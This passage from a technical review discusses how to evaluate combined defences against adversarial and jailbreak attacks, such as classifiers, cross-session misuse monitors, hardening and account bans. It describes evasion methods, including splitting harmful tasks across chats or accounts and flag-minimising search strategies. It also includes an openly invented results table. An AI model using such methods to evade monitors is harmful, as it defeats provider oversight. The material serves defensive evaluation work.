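The cost saving is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the final system's score is based on a single jailbreak. If the first and final systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time.

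Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the original classifiers' 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. Compared with that, the improvement is modest. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. Some of these will have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower. Wrongful refusals probably affect mostly people with scientific questions, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

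Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, we could be 95% confident that such attackers need more than about 580 hours on average to find one. But the chance of success per hour varies between attackers. The paid programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the version with a small classifier followed by a large one, yet experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

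### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated black-box search got past classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The search drew so many flags that the researchers recommend monitoring across many queries. Their test accounts were exempt from bans, so they did not measure the full combination of defences.

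That search triggered a series of flags, but an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions may trigger none. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that safety training seldom interferes with this approach. They split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and put them to eight models, which refused 3% of the questions outright and another 7% in part. GPT-5.2 partially refused 19% of the questions, but its answers were often still useful once another model had combined them.

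Liao and colleagues then built a monitor that searches earlier conversations for questions serving the same hidden purpose. Ordinary search tools match text by meaning, so they don't help much when the parts of a task concern different subjects. Someone planning to sell fake concert tickets might ask about security features in one chat and home printing in another. The researchers therefore trained a small search model to place questions from the same task close together. A guard model then reads the new question alongside the closest matches.

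With one match, a mid-sized guard model flagged 52% of the harmful questions, and with five it flagged 74%. About 91% of the questions it flagged were harmful, but that figure would be lower in real traffic, where harmful questions are much rarer. If half the test questions were harmful, the model wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one question in 1,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 100 would be correct.

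The search also became less reliable among similar-looking questions. In a collection of 50,000 real user queries, its top match belonged to the right task about 96% of the time. Adding a few closely related questions from other tasks for each test question reduced this to 77%. With whole competing tasks also added, the search models in the study reached only 51% to 62% on harmful tasks. Liao and colleagues describe their method as a way to pick out conversations for closer review rather than a complete defence, and warn that attackers could evade it by using several accounts or adding unrelated questions.

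A monitor that recognises misuse may still flag it too early or too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and marked when each harmful one turned dangerous. They counted a flag as timely if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that carried out the goal. When users had split up a harmful task, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful transcripts, but their first flag was timely in only 14% to 50%. The mistimed flags nearly always came too early.

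In these results, the monitors were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, 200 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final classifier system refused. Several monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun to do harm. Stopping such a conversation achieves little, but a run of refused requests may be a sign that an attacker is searching for a jailbreak. A service could therefore use the same flag for account enforcement, watching the account without interrupting it.

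Some of the transcripts contained prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. On these transcripts, a monitor that looked for harmful intent in the conversation did about as well as guessing. A second monitor saw the same conversations but judged the agent's actions, and it ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one more than 98% of the time. Account enforcement is poorly suited to this attack because the account belongs to the victim. The study covered single transcripts, and Pramod and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how well monitors would work against someone deliberately evading them.

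The closest thing to a real test of monitoring across accounts comes from large copying campaigns, in which a rival developer collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from company reports that services probably recognise these campaigns only in hindsight. The attackers reportedly use many accounts in different places, so their queries are hard to connect. A request for a mathematical proof also looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a copier, which is the difficulty behind the theorem on unlinkable identities. Banning the accounts afterwards can stop further copying, but the developer keeps the answers it has already collected.

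A simpler safeguard is to block cybersecurity questions from everyone. Javaheri and colleagues cite an attempt to copy Claude Fable 5's cyber skills that reportedly failed because the model's safeguards did this. Such a block needs no linkage, but it also keeps the answers from honest users.

### Privacy and stored conversations

A service can compare a conversation with earlier ones only if it keeps some record of them. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. If a monitor could look back only that far, an attacker could spread a task over several months to avoid detection. Keeping data longer would close this gap but expose more private material to leaks or misuse.

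Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve before using their monitor. They also warn that an innocent user's unrelated questions could look harmful when the monitor combines them. Keeping numerical summaries instead of full text might reduce the privacy risk, but a person reviewing a flag or an appeal would usually need to read what the user wrote.

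### Do real attackers search?

Most laboratory studies of black-box attacks assume an attacker who sends thousands of carefully chosen queries. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that real attackers seldom do this. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently. In July 2022 alone, there were 9,000 such phishing pages. Most of these differed from anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used simple tricks known for decades.

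A 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors also suggested that researchers are wrong to measure attackers' effort in queries. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the winners spent more time to save queries. If real attackers prefer to save time, as the third-placed team did, hardening that forces them to send more queries may deter them less than laboratory results imply.

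But an absence of recorded attacks could also mean that defences work or that nobody recognises the attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's spam detection. The first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those based on repeated queries. The system also delays its verdict, so spammers may get no clear answer to learn from. Few query-based attacks would succeed against a service like this because it already has an active defence. The researchers concede that they can't yet prove what real attackers do.

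Some later work supports the objection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed documented "real-world" attacks and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) tested attacks on commercial image services and found them less effective than earlier papers had claimed. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders usually can't query the detector at all, and that simple changes made blindly are more practical. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of recorded attacks, so it adds little independent evidence on that point.

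The objection in the title also applies to fewer attacks than it seems to, because an attacker can search without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers might not use gradients but could try random changes and keep the best. The label-only searches in earlier sections also need only the service's answers.

Attackers have more reason to persist against language models, since one jailbreak can unlock many answers. The public test showed that people will make hundreds of attempts by hand for a prize, though contestants have no reason to fear a ban. In the copying campaigns, real adversaries sent large volumes of queries through many accounts, although they were collecting answers rather than looking for a weakness. Real attackers also divided their work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's coding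 agent.

The objection therefore weakens the case for detectors that look only for near-copies of one input, and for hardening a model only against tiny changes to images. It is much less persuasive against account monitoring in general, because recorded misuse often involves many queries, many accounts or both.

### What company reports cannot show

A company can count the attacks it detects but not the ones it misses. Suppose it bans 900 accounts for misuse. It caught 90% of attackers if 100 others went unnoticed, but only about 9% if 9,000 did, and it would publish the same number of bans in both cases. A fall in that number could mean either that fewer people are attacking or that more attackers are escaping detection. Similarly, Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 means only that its own tests and its partners' tests hadn't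 found one.

The reports also don't separate what each layer contributes. The automated test in 2025 comes closest, since it measured safety training with and without classifiers, but it didn't test classifiers around a model without safety training, and it didn't include account enforcement. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2025 work as showing that the classifiers are the main influence on how robust the whole system is. If so, hardening may add little once the classifiers are strong, at least for questions about chemical and biological weapons. With Astra, OpenAI instead put more effort into the model's own refusals. Astra's higher refusal rate doesn't show whether the service as a whole became more robust, since the classifiers may already block the requests that the model now refuses.

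## What an evaluation of a combined defence should include

In real traffic, an operator can't count the attacks that nobody noticed. In a test it can, because the testers run the attacks themselves and can switch each defence on or off. But tests can mislead too, and many of the errors come from skipping a step or doing it too late. A sound test of hardening with an active defence has seven steps:

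1. Fix the attacker's goal, the distance limit, the budgets and the pass mark.
2. Build four versions of the service: one with neither defence, one with each defence alone, and one with both.
3. Set the detector's threshold on harmless traffic, so that the false positive rate is the same in both versions that have a detector.
4. Attack every version with each kind of attacker, retuning the attack each time.
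5. Attack the complete service through the interface that customers use.
6. Run harmless traffic through all four versions with no attack under way.
7. Repeat the attacks and publish the uncertainty.

### Setting the standard

The distance limit should follow from the radius that the model was trained for. If testers choose it after seeing the results, they can often find a limit at which the defence passes. The success rates that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues reported on hardened CIFAR-10 models were hard to interpret because no training radius was stated. They call such thresholds arbitrary and warn that changing them can greatly affect the results.

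An evaluation is more useful if it reports attack success at half and twice the training radius as well as at the radius itself. Successful attacks within the radius mean the training didn't work as intended. If attacks succeed only beyond it, but people still recognise the altered pictures easily, the operator needs to train the model with a larger radius or add another defence against those changes.

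The testers also need a rule for counting attempts. Luo and Han point out that some papers average over all attempts, while others count a target as lost if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, independently, an attacker with 20 attempts has a success rate of 10% by the first rule and 88% by the second. Operators should usually care about the second rate, which rises with the number of attempts even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier ones. When Luo and Han repeated plain harmful requests to Vicuna, it answered 58% of them within 5 attempts, 83% within 15 and 98% within 80. They therefore gave competing attacks the same total number of queries, so an attack with more variants got fewer tries of each.

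### Attackers to test separately

| Attacker | What the testers provide | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A substitute model, similar training data and a few queries | Weak hardening that a query monitor would never notice |
| Label-only search | One account and the service's final answers | Whether the defences stop an ordinary search |
| Many accounts | The same search, spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 accounts | How far detection relies on linkage |
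| Attacker who knows the defence | Its design, its code and a copy to practise on, but not the model's weights | Whether the protection survives once its workings are public |

Averaging the success rates of these attackers would be misleading. If a service stops every search but lets 60% of transfer attacks through, the average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who picks the better method succeeds 60% of the time. The attacker who knows the defence should be allowed to use and combine any of the methods in the table, for instance by starting a search from a transfer example.

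An attacker who adapts to the defence is the hardest to simulate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the original papers had tested an attack designed for their defence, yet better attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how the new one differed. The paper recommends judging a defence only on attacks built for it and treating older attacks as a sanity check, because someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop a particular attack.

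Software can do part of this work. Reinforcement learning can tune how far an attack rotates its images, but a person has to think of rotating them. AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely by hand. A test should therefore include both automatic tuning and some days of work by people who didn't build the defence and want to break it.

### Why all four versions matter

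Many papers claim that combining their defence with adversarial training works better than using either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations did worse than adversarial training by itself. One example is ME-Net, which deletes random pixels from a picture and reconstructs the rest before classifying it. With adversarial training added, it kept about 50% accuracy under an attack like the one in its original evaluation. A stronger attack, which averaged over the random deletions, reduced this to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%. Without that last figure, the combination would still have looked better than an undefended model, and the operator would have added a component that lowered accuracy under attack.

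Testers must put the same effort into attacking each of the four versions. Otherwise, a defence may seem to help only because they tried less hard to beat it. They should also replay the best attack from each version against the other three and keep the highest success rate for each version. This replay is needed because an attack may find stronger prompts on one version than on another, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack on Llama 2 did when it worked through one of the safeguards instead of on the bare model.

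Testers can check whether they have tried hard enough by increasing the effort. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps in one attack and restarted it ten times, the defence lost only about one more percentage point of accuracy, which suggested that the attack was close to its limit. If the success rate is still rising when the practice budget runs out, the measured rate is only a lower bound on what a more patient attacker would achieve.

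The complete service should be attacked separately because results for the parts don't reliably predict how the whole will perform, as the tests of stacked safeguards around Vicuna showed. Real interfaces also impose limits that laboratory code ignores. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) attacked a commercial detector of sexual images that accepts only ordinary image files, in which each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Many published attacks change colour values by much less than 1, so they need rewriting before they work at all. This detector was much harder to evade than the laboratory models, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that rounding was the reason. An operator who tested only in the laboratory might wrongly credit the defence with protection that comes from the file format, or miss that this protection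 disappears if the service starts accepting a finer format.

### What an attack costs

An evaluation should plot the attack's success rate against the number of queries, because the rate at a single query budget can hide a defence's effect. The tuned HopSkipJump attack of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues succeeded on every target within 5,000 queries against both the ordinary and the hardened CIFAR-10 models when neither had an active defence. After 1,000 queries, the average distance from the original picture was 3.14 on the ordinary model and 3.64 on the hardened one. After 2,000 queries, the averages were 1.31 and 1.77. Hardening therefore seems to have delayed the attack, even though the success rate at 5,000 queries was 100% for both models.

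The results should also report practice queries separately. An attacker who practises with 100,000 queries and then attacks 1,000 pictures adds only 100 queries per picture, but for an attacker with a single target, practice may account for most of the queries.

Some queries also cost the attacker more than others. Uploading holiday photographs to a social network costs almost nothing, but uploading a picture that the filter recognises as forbidden can lead to a suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the classifier itself puts it in the forbidden category, and they write the attacker's cost as

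$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts the flagged ones, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they guess that a flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Because the ratio varies between services, they recommend reporting both counts so that readers can put in their own prices.

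The distinction between total queries and flagged queries changes which attack is best. In every label-only attack that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, at least half of the queries were flagged, partly because the attacks use binary search to find the decision boundary. Locating the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance this way takes about ten queries, and about half of them are flagged. An attacker can instead start on the permitted side and move towards the forbidden picture in steps of a thousandth of the distance, stopping at the first flag. This takes up to 1,000 queries but triggers only one flag. Searching in coarse steps and then in fine ones takes about 63 queries and triggers two flags.

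The RayS attack needed 225 queries to reach a given level of distortion on the commercial detector, which flagged 172 of them. A version with the cautious search needed 311 queries, but the detector flagged only 79. If each account could commit seven violations before being restricted, as on Facebook, the attacker would need 25 accounts for the ordinary version and 12 for the cautious one. The cautious version costs the attacker less whenever $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is roughly equal to $c_0$ or larger.

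The same trick is much less useful with HopSkipJump. It cut the number of flagged queries by about a third but raised the total number of queries from 1,752 to more than a million, so it saves the attacker money only if a flag costs several thousand times as much as an ordinary query. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day, so a million uploads from one account would also take more than a year. An evaluation should therefore report the time an attack takes as well as its cost, including the time needed to open new accounts.

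Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against stateful detection. The cautious search sends long runs of nearly identical images, so the detector might flag it even if the classifier does not. Testers should count the queries that the classifier blocks separately from those that the detector flags. A transfer attack may have no queries blocked or flagged, in which case it mainly needs data and computing time.

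### False alarms and the base rate

If a service receives 10 million harmless queries a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector will raise 10,000 false alarms a day. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people.

How many alarms are real depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of all queries belong to attacks, and the detector flags a share $t$ of attack queries and a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

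$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this to the same service, with a detector that catches 90% of attack queries.

| Attack queries a day | Share of all traffic | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 10 million | 50% | 9 million | 10,000 | 99.9% |

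Many laboratory tests resemble the bottom row, while an ordinary day at most services is probably closer to the top row. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid the F1 score, a popular measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The same detector has an F1 of 0.95 in the bottom row and 0.15 in the top row, but its detection rate at a fixed false positive rate doesn't change.

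An operator can act on accounts instead of single queries, which helps because an attacker usually sends many queries. Suppose the harmless traffic comes from 100,000 people who each send 100 queries a day. If false alarms are independent, acting on an account's first alarm would affect about 9,500 of these people every day, while waiting for the third would affect about 15. But waiting gives little protection to the owner of a security camera, whose repetitive queries tend to trigger false alarms together.

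The harmless traffic in a test should therefore include such repetitive queries and harmless queries that resemble forbidden ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their probes to block 1% of general instructions. On harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones, it raised the refusal rate from 8% to 26%. An operator whose customers often send such requests would have badly underestimated the number of wrongful refusals by relying on the 1% figure.

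An evaluation should count wrong answers and refusals separately, because a customer can see a refusal but may act on a wrong answer. It also needs enough harmless queries to measure a low false positive rate. Even if a detector flags none of 3,000 independent harmless queries, its true rate could still be 0.1%.

### Choosing what happens after a flag

The same detector can protect a service well or badly depending on the response to a flag.

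| Response | What the attacker learns | What a wrongly flagged user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | This query triggered the detector | One answer, but the user knows it is missing and can complain or try again |
| Misdirection | A label that may be false | A correct answer, probably without knowing it |
| Delayed ban | At least one of many recent queries triggered the detector | The account, perhaps long after the query that caused the ban |

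If the service rejects flagged queries, an attacker can locate a fixed similarity threshold to within a thousandth of its range in about ten tries by varying the distance between two queries. But honest users are better off with a rejection than a false answer, provided the service explains how to appeal.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues chose misdirection over rejecting queries because it reveals less, but they didn't test a version of their defence that rejected queries, so their results don't show how much the choice helped. An attacker can also look for false answers by sending pictures whose labels are obvious. If the service labels a clear photograph of a truck correctly but labels a nearly identical copy a frog, the second answer is probably false. Hardening might make false answers easier to spot, because a hardened model should rarely change its label after such a small alteration.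 The attacker who knows the defence should try this in the test.

The choice of false label also matters. In a filter with only two labels, "forbidden" and "allowed", returning the second most likely label would let a forbidden picture through whenever the detector flagged it. MalProtect avoids this problem by always answering "malware", but if it flags a harmless program by mistake, the developer's customers may be unable to install that program.

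Bans can make an attack more expensive without lowering its success rate, so measuring only the success rate would miss their effect. A delayed ban is the harshest response for an honest user, who loses the whole service and may not know which query to explain in an appeal. A fair comparison would test an attacker who knows the defence against each response, with the detector's threshold unchanged.

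### Overlap, repeats and referrals

Testers can check whether two defences miss the same attacks by recording a set of attacks and replaying it against each defence alone. They should report the joint miss rate beside the product of the separate miss rates, which is the joint rate expected if the defences miss attacks independently. For a stateful detector, they need to replay whole attacks, because a single query provides little evidence without the earlier ones. A flag should count as a catch only if it comes before the attacker has a working adversarial example. Replay helps explain a result but can't replace an attack on the complete service, because a recorded attack doesn't adapt.

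Some safeguards refer doubtful cases to a person instead of allowing or blocking them, and how an evaluation counts these referrals can change its conclusions. In Yang's tests, one AI judge referred 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. Counting those referrals as catches rather than misses lowers its miss rate by 8.4 percentage points. Counting referrals this way reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred more cases. A referral is a catch only if someone reviews it in time and decides correctly. Until the operator has measured how often that happens, the evaluation should report results both with referrals counted as catches and with them counted as misses.

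Repeated runs can also overturn a result. When Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for shared weaknesses in the safeguards around Llama 2, the correlation between their first two attack runs on the model without safeguards was 0.504, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards then exceeded it. Neither result was reliable, because so few attacks succeeded on this model.

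The number of targets limits how small a difference a test can detect. With the 100 targets that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used, a drop in attack success from 34% to 25% could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, a study would need about 400 targets per version of the service, or somewhat fewer if it compares results target by target.

Grading the results with a language model adds errors. In 4.7% of repeated calls with the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader changed its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded. It also sometimes refused to give a verdict, mostly when the attack had produced something harmful. Treating those refusals as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. A person should check a sample of the grades, including every type of case that the grader refuses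 to judge.

Finally, a test report should list the exact version of every model used. Yang asked a provider for one version of a judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field in each call's record. The substitutions were concentrated in one of the three collections of test cases, so their effect could easily have been mistaken for a difference between the collections. Updating the model or moving the detector's threshold can also change the results, so an operator who does either needs to repeat at least the most successful attacks.

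### Reading a results table

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe an image service whose operator tested all four versions on the same 1,000 targets, at the distance the hardened model was trained for. The detector rejects suspicious queries, and the service bans an account at its third flag. Each account costs the attacker \$5 and takes 15 minutes to obtain, and 10,000 queries cost \$10 and take an hour. The operator decided in advance to accept an attack success rate of up to 15%, a loss of accuracy of up to 3 percentage points, and flags on up to 0.1% of ordinary queries and 1% of camera frames.

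| Invented results | Neither | Hardening only | Active defence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | | |
| Transfer attack, one query | 60% | 8% | 59% | 8% |
| Search from one account, 1,000 queries | 71% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Search from one account, 10,000 queries | 99% | 44% | 7% | 2% |
| Search from up to 100 accounts, 10,000 queries | 99% | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Attacker who knows the defence, 10,000 queries | 99% | 46% | 63% | 12% |
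| **Average cost of the search from up to 100 accounts** | | | | |
| Queries per target | 2,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| Queries flagged by the detector | – | – | 120 | 180 |
| Accounts per target | 1 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Time per target | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours | 16 hours |
| Money per success, including failed attempts | \$7 | \$27 | \$986 | \$5,150 |
| **Recorded attacks, replayed** | | | | |
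| Missed | 100% | 40% | 30% | 17% |
| **Harmless traffic, no attack under way** | | | | |
| Correct answers | 95.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary queries flagged | – | – | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Camera frames flagged | – | – | 4% | 4% |

The last two columns show what hardening adds to the active defence. An attacker who knows the defence succeeds on 63% of targets without hardening and on 12% with it. Most of the difference comes from the transfer attack, which the active defence hardly affects. A successful search against the active defence costs \$986, but this does little to deter an attacker who can instead send a transfer example and succeed 59% of the time with one query.

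The second and fourth columns show what the active defence adds to hardening. It adds no protection against transfer attacks, but it cuts the success rate of the many-account search from 44% to 6%, and that of the attacker who knows the defence from 46% to 12%. With 1,000 targets, the 95% interval around 12% runs from about 10% to 14%, so the combination meets the security standard, which neither defence meets alone.

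If the two reductions multiplied, the search from many accounts would succeed 9% of the time against both defences. The measured rate is 6%, about three standard errors lower, so the defences may strengthen each other slightly in relative terms. The calculation is less useful for the attacker who knows the defence, because that attacker probably uses a search in the second column and a transfer example in the third. If the defences failed independently, 12% of the replayed attacks would get past both, but 17% do. The detector catches only 58% of the attacks that get past the hardened model, compared with 70% of all attacks.

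Hardening lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, or 25,000 extra wrong answers per million harmless queries. The active defence adds only 0.2 points on ordinary pictures, and the total loss of 2.7 points is within the limit. However, it flags 4% of camera frames, which is over the limit. At that rate, a camera that sends one frame a second would get its third flag and lose its account after about 75 seconds on average. The active defence therefore adds enough security but isn't ready for use. The operator could raise the number of flags before a ban or exempt registered cameras, but an attacker might exploit either change, so the attacks on the complete service would have to be rerun.
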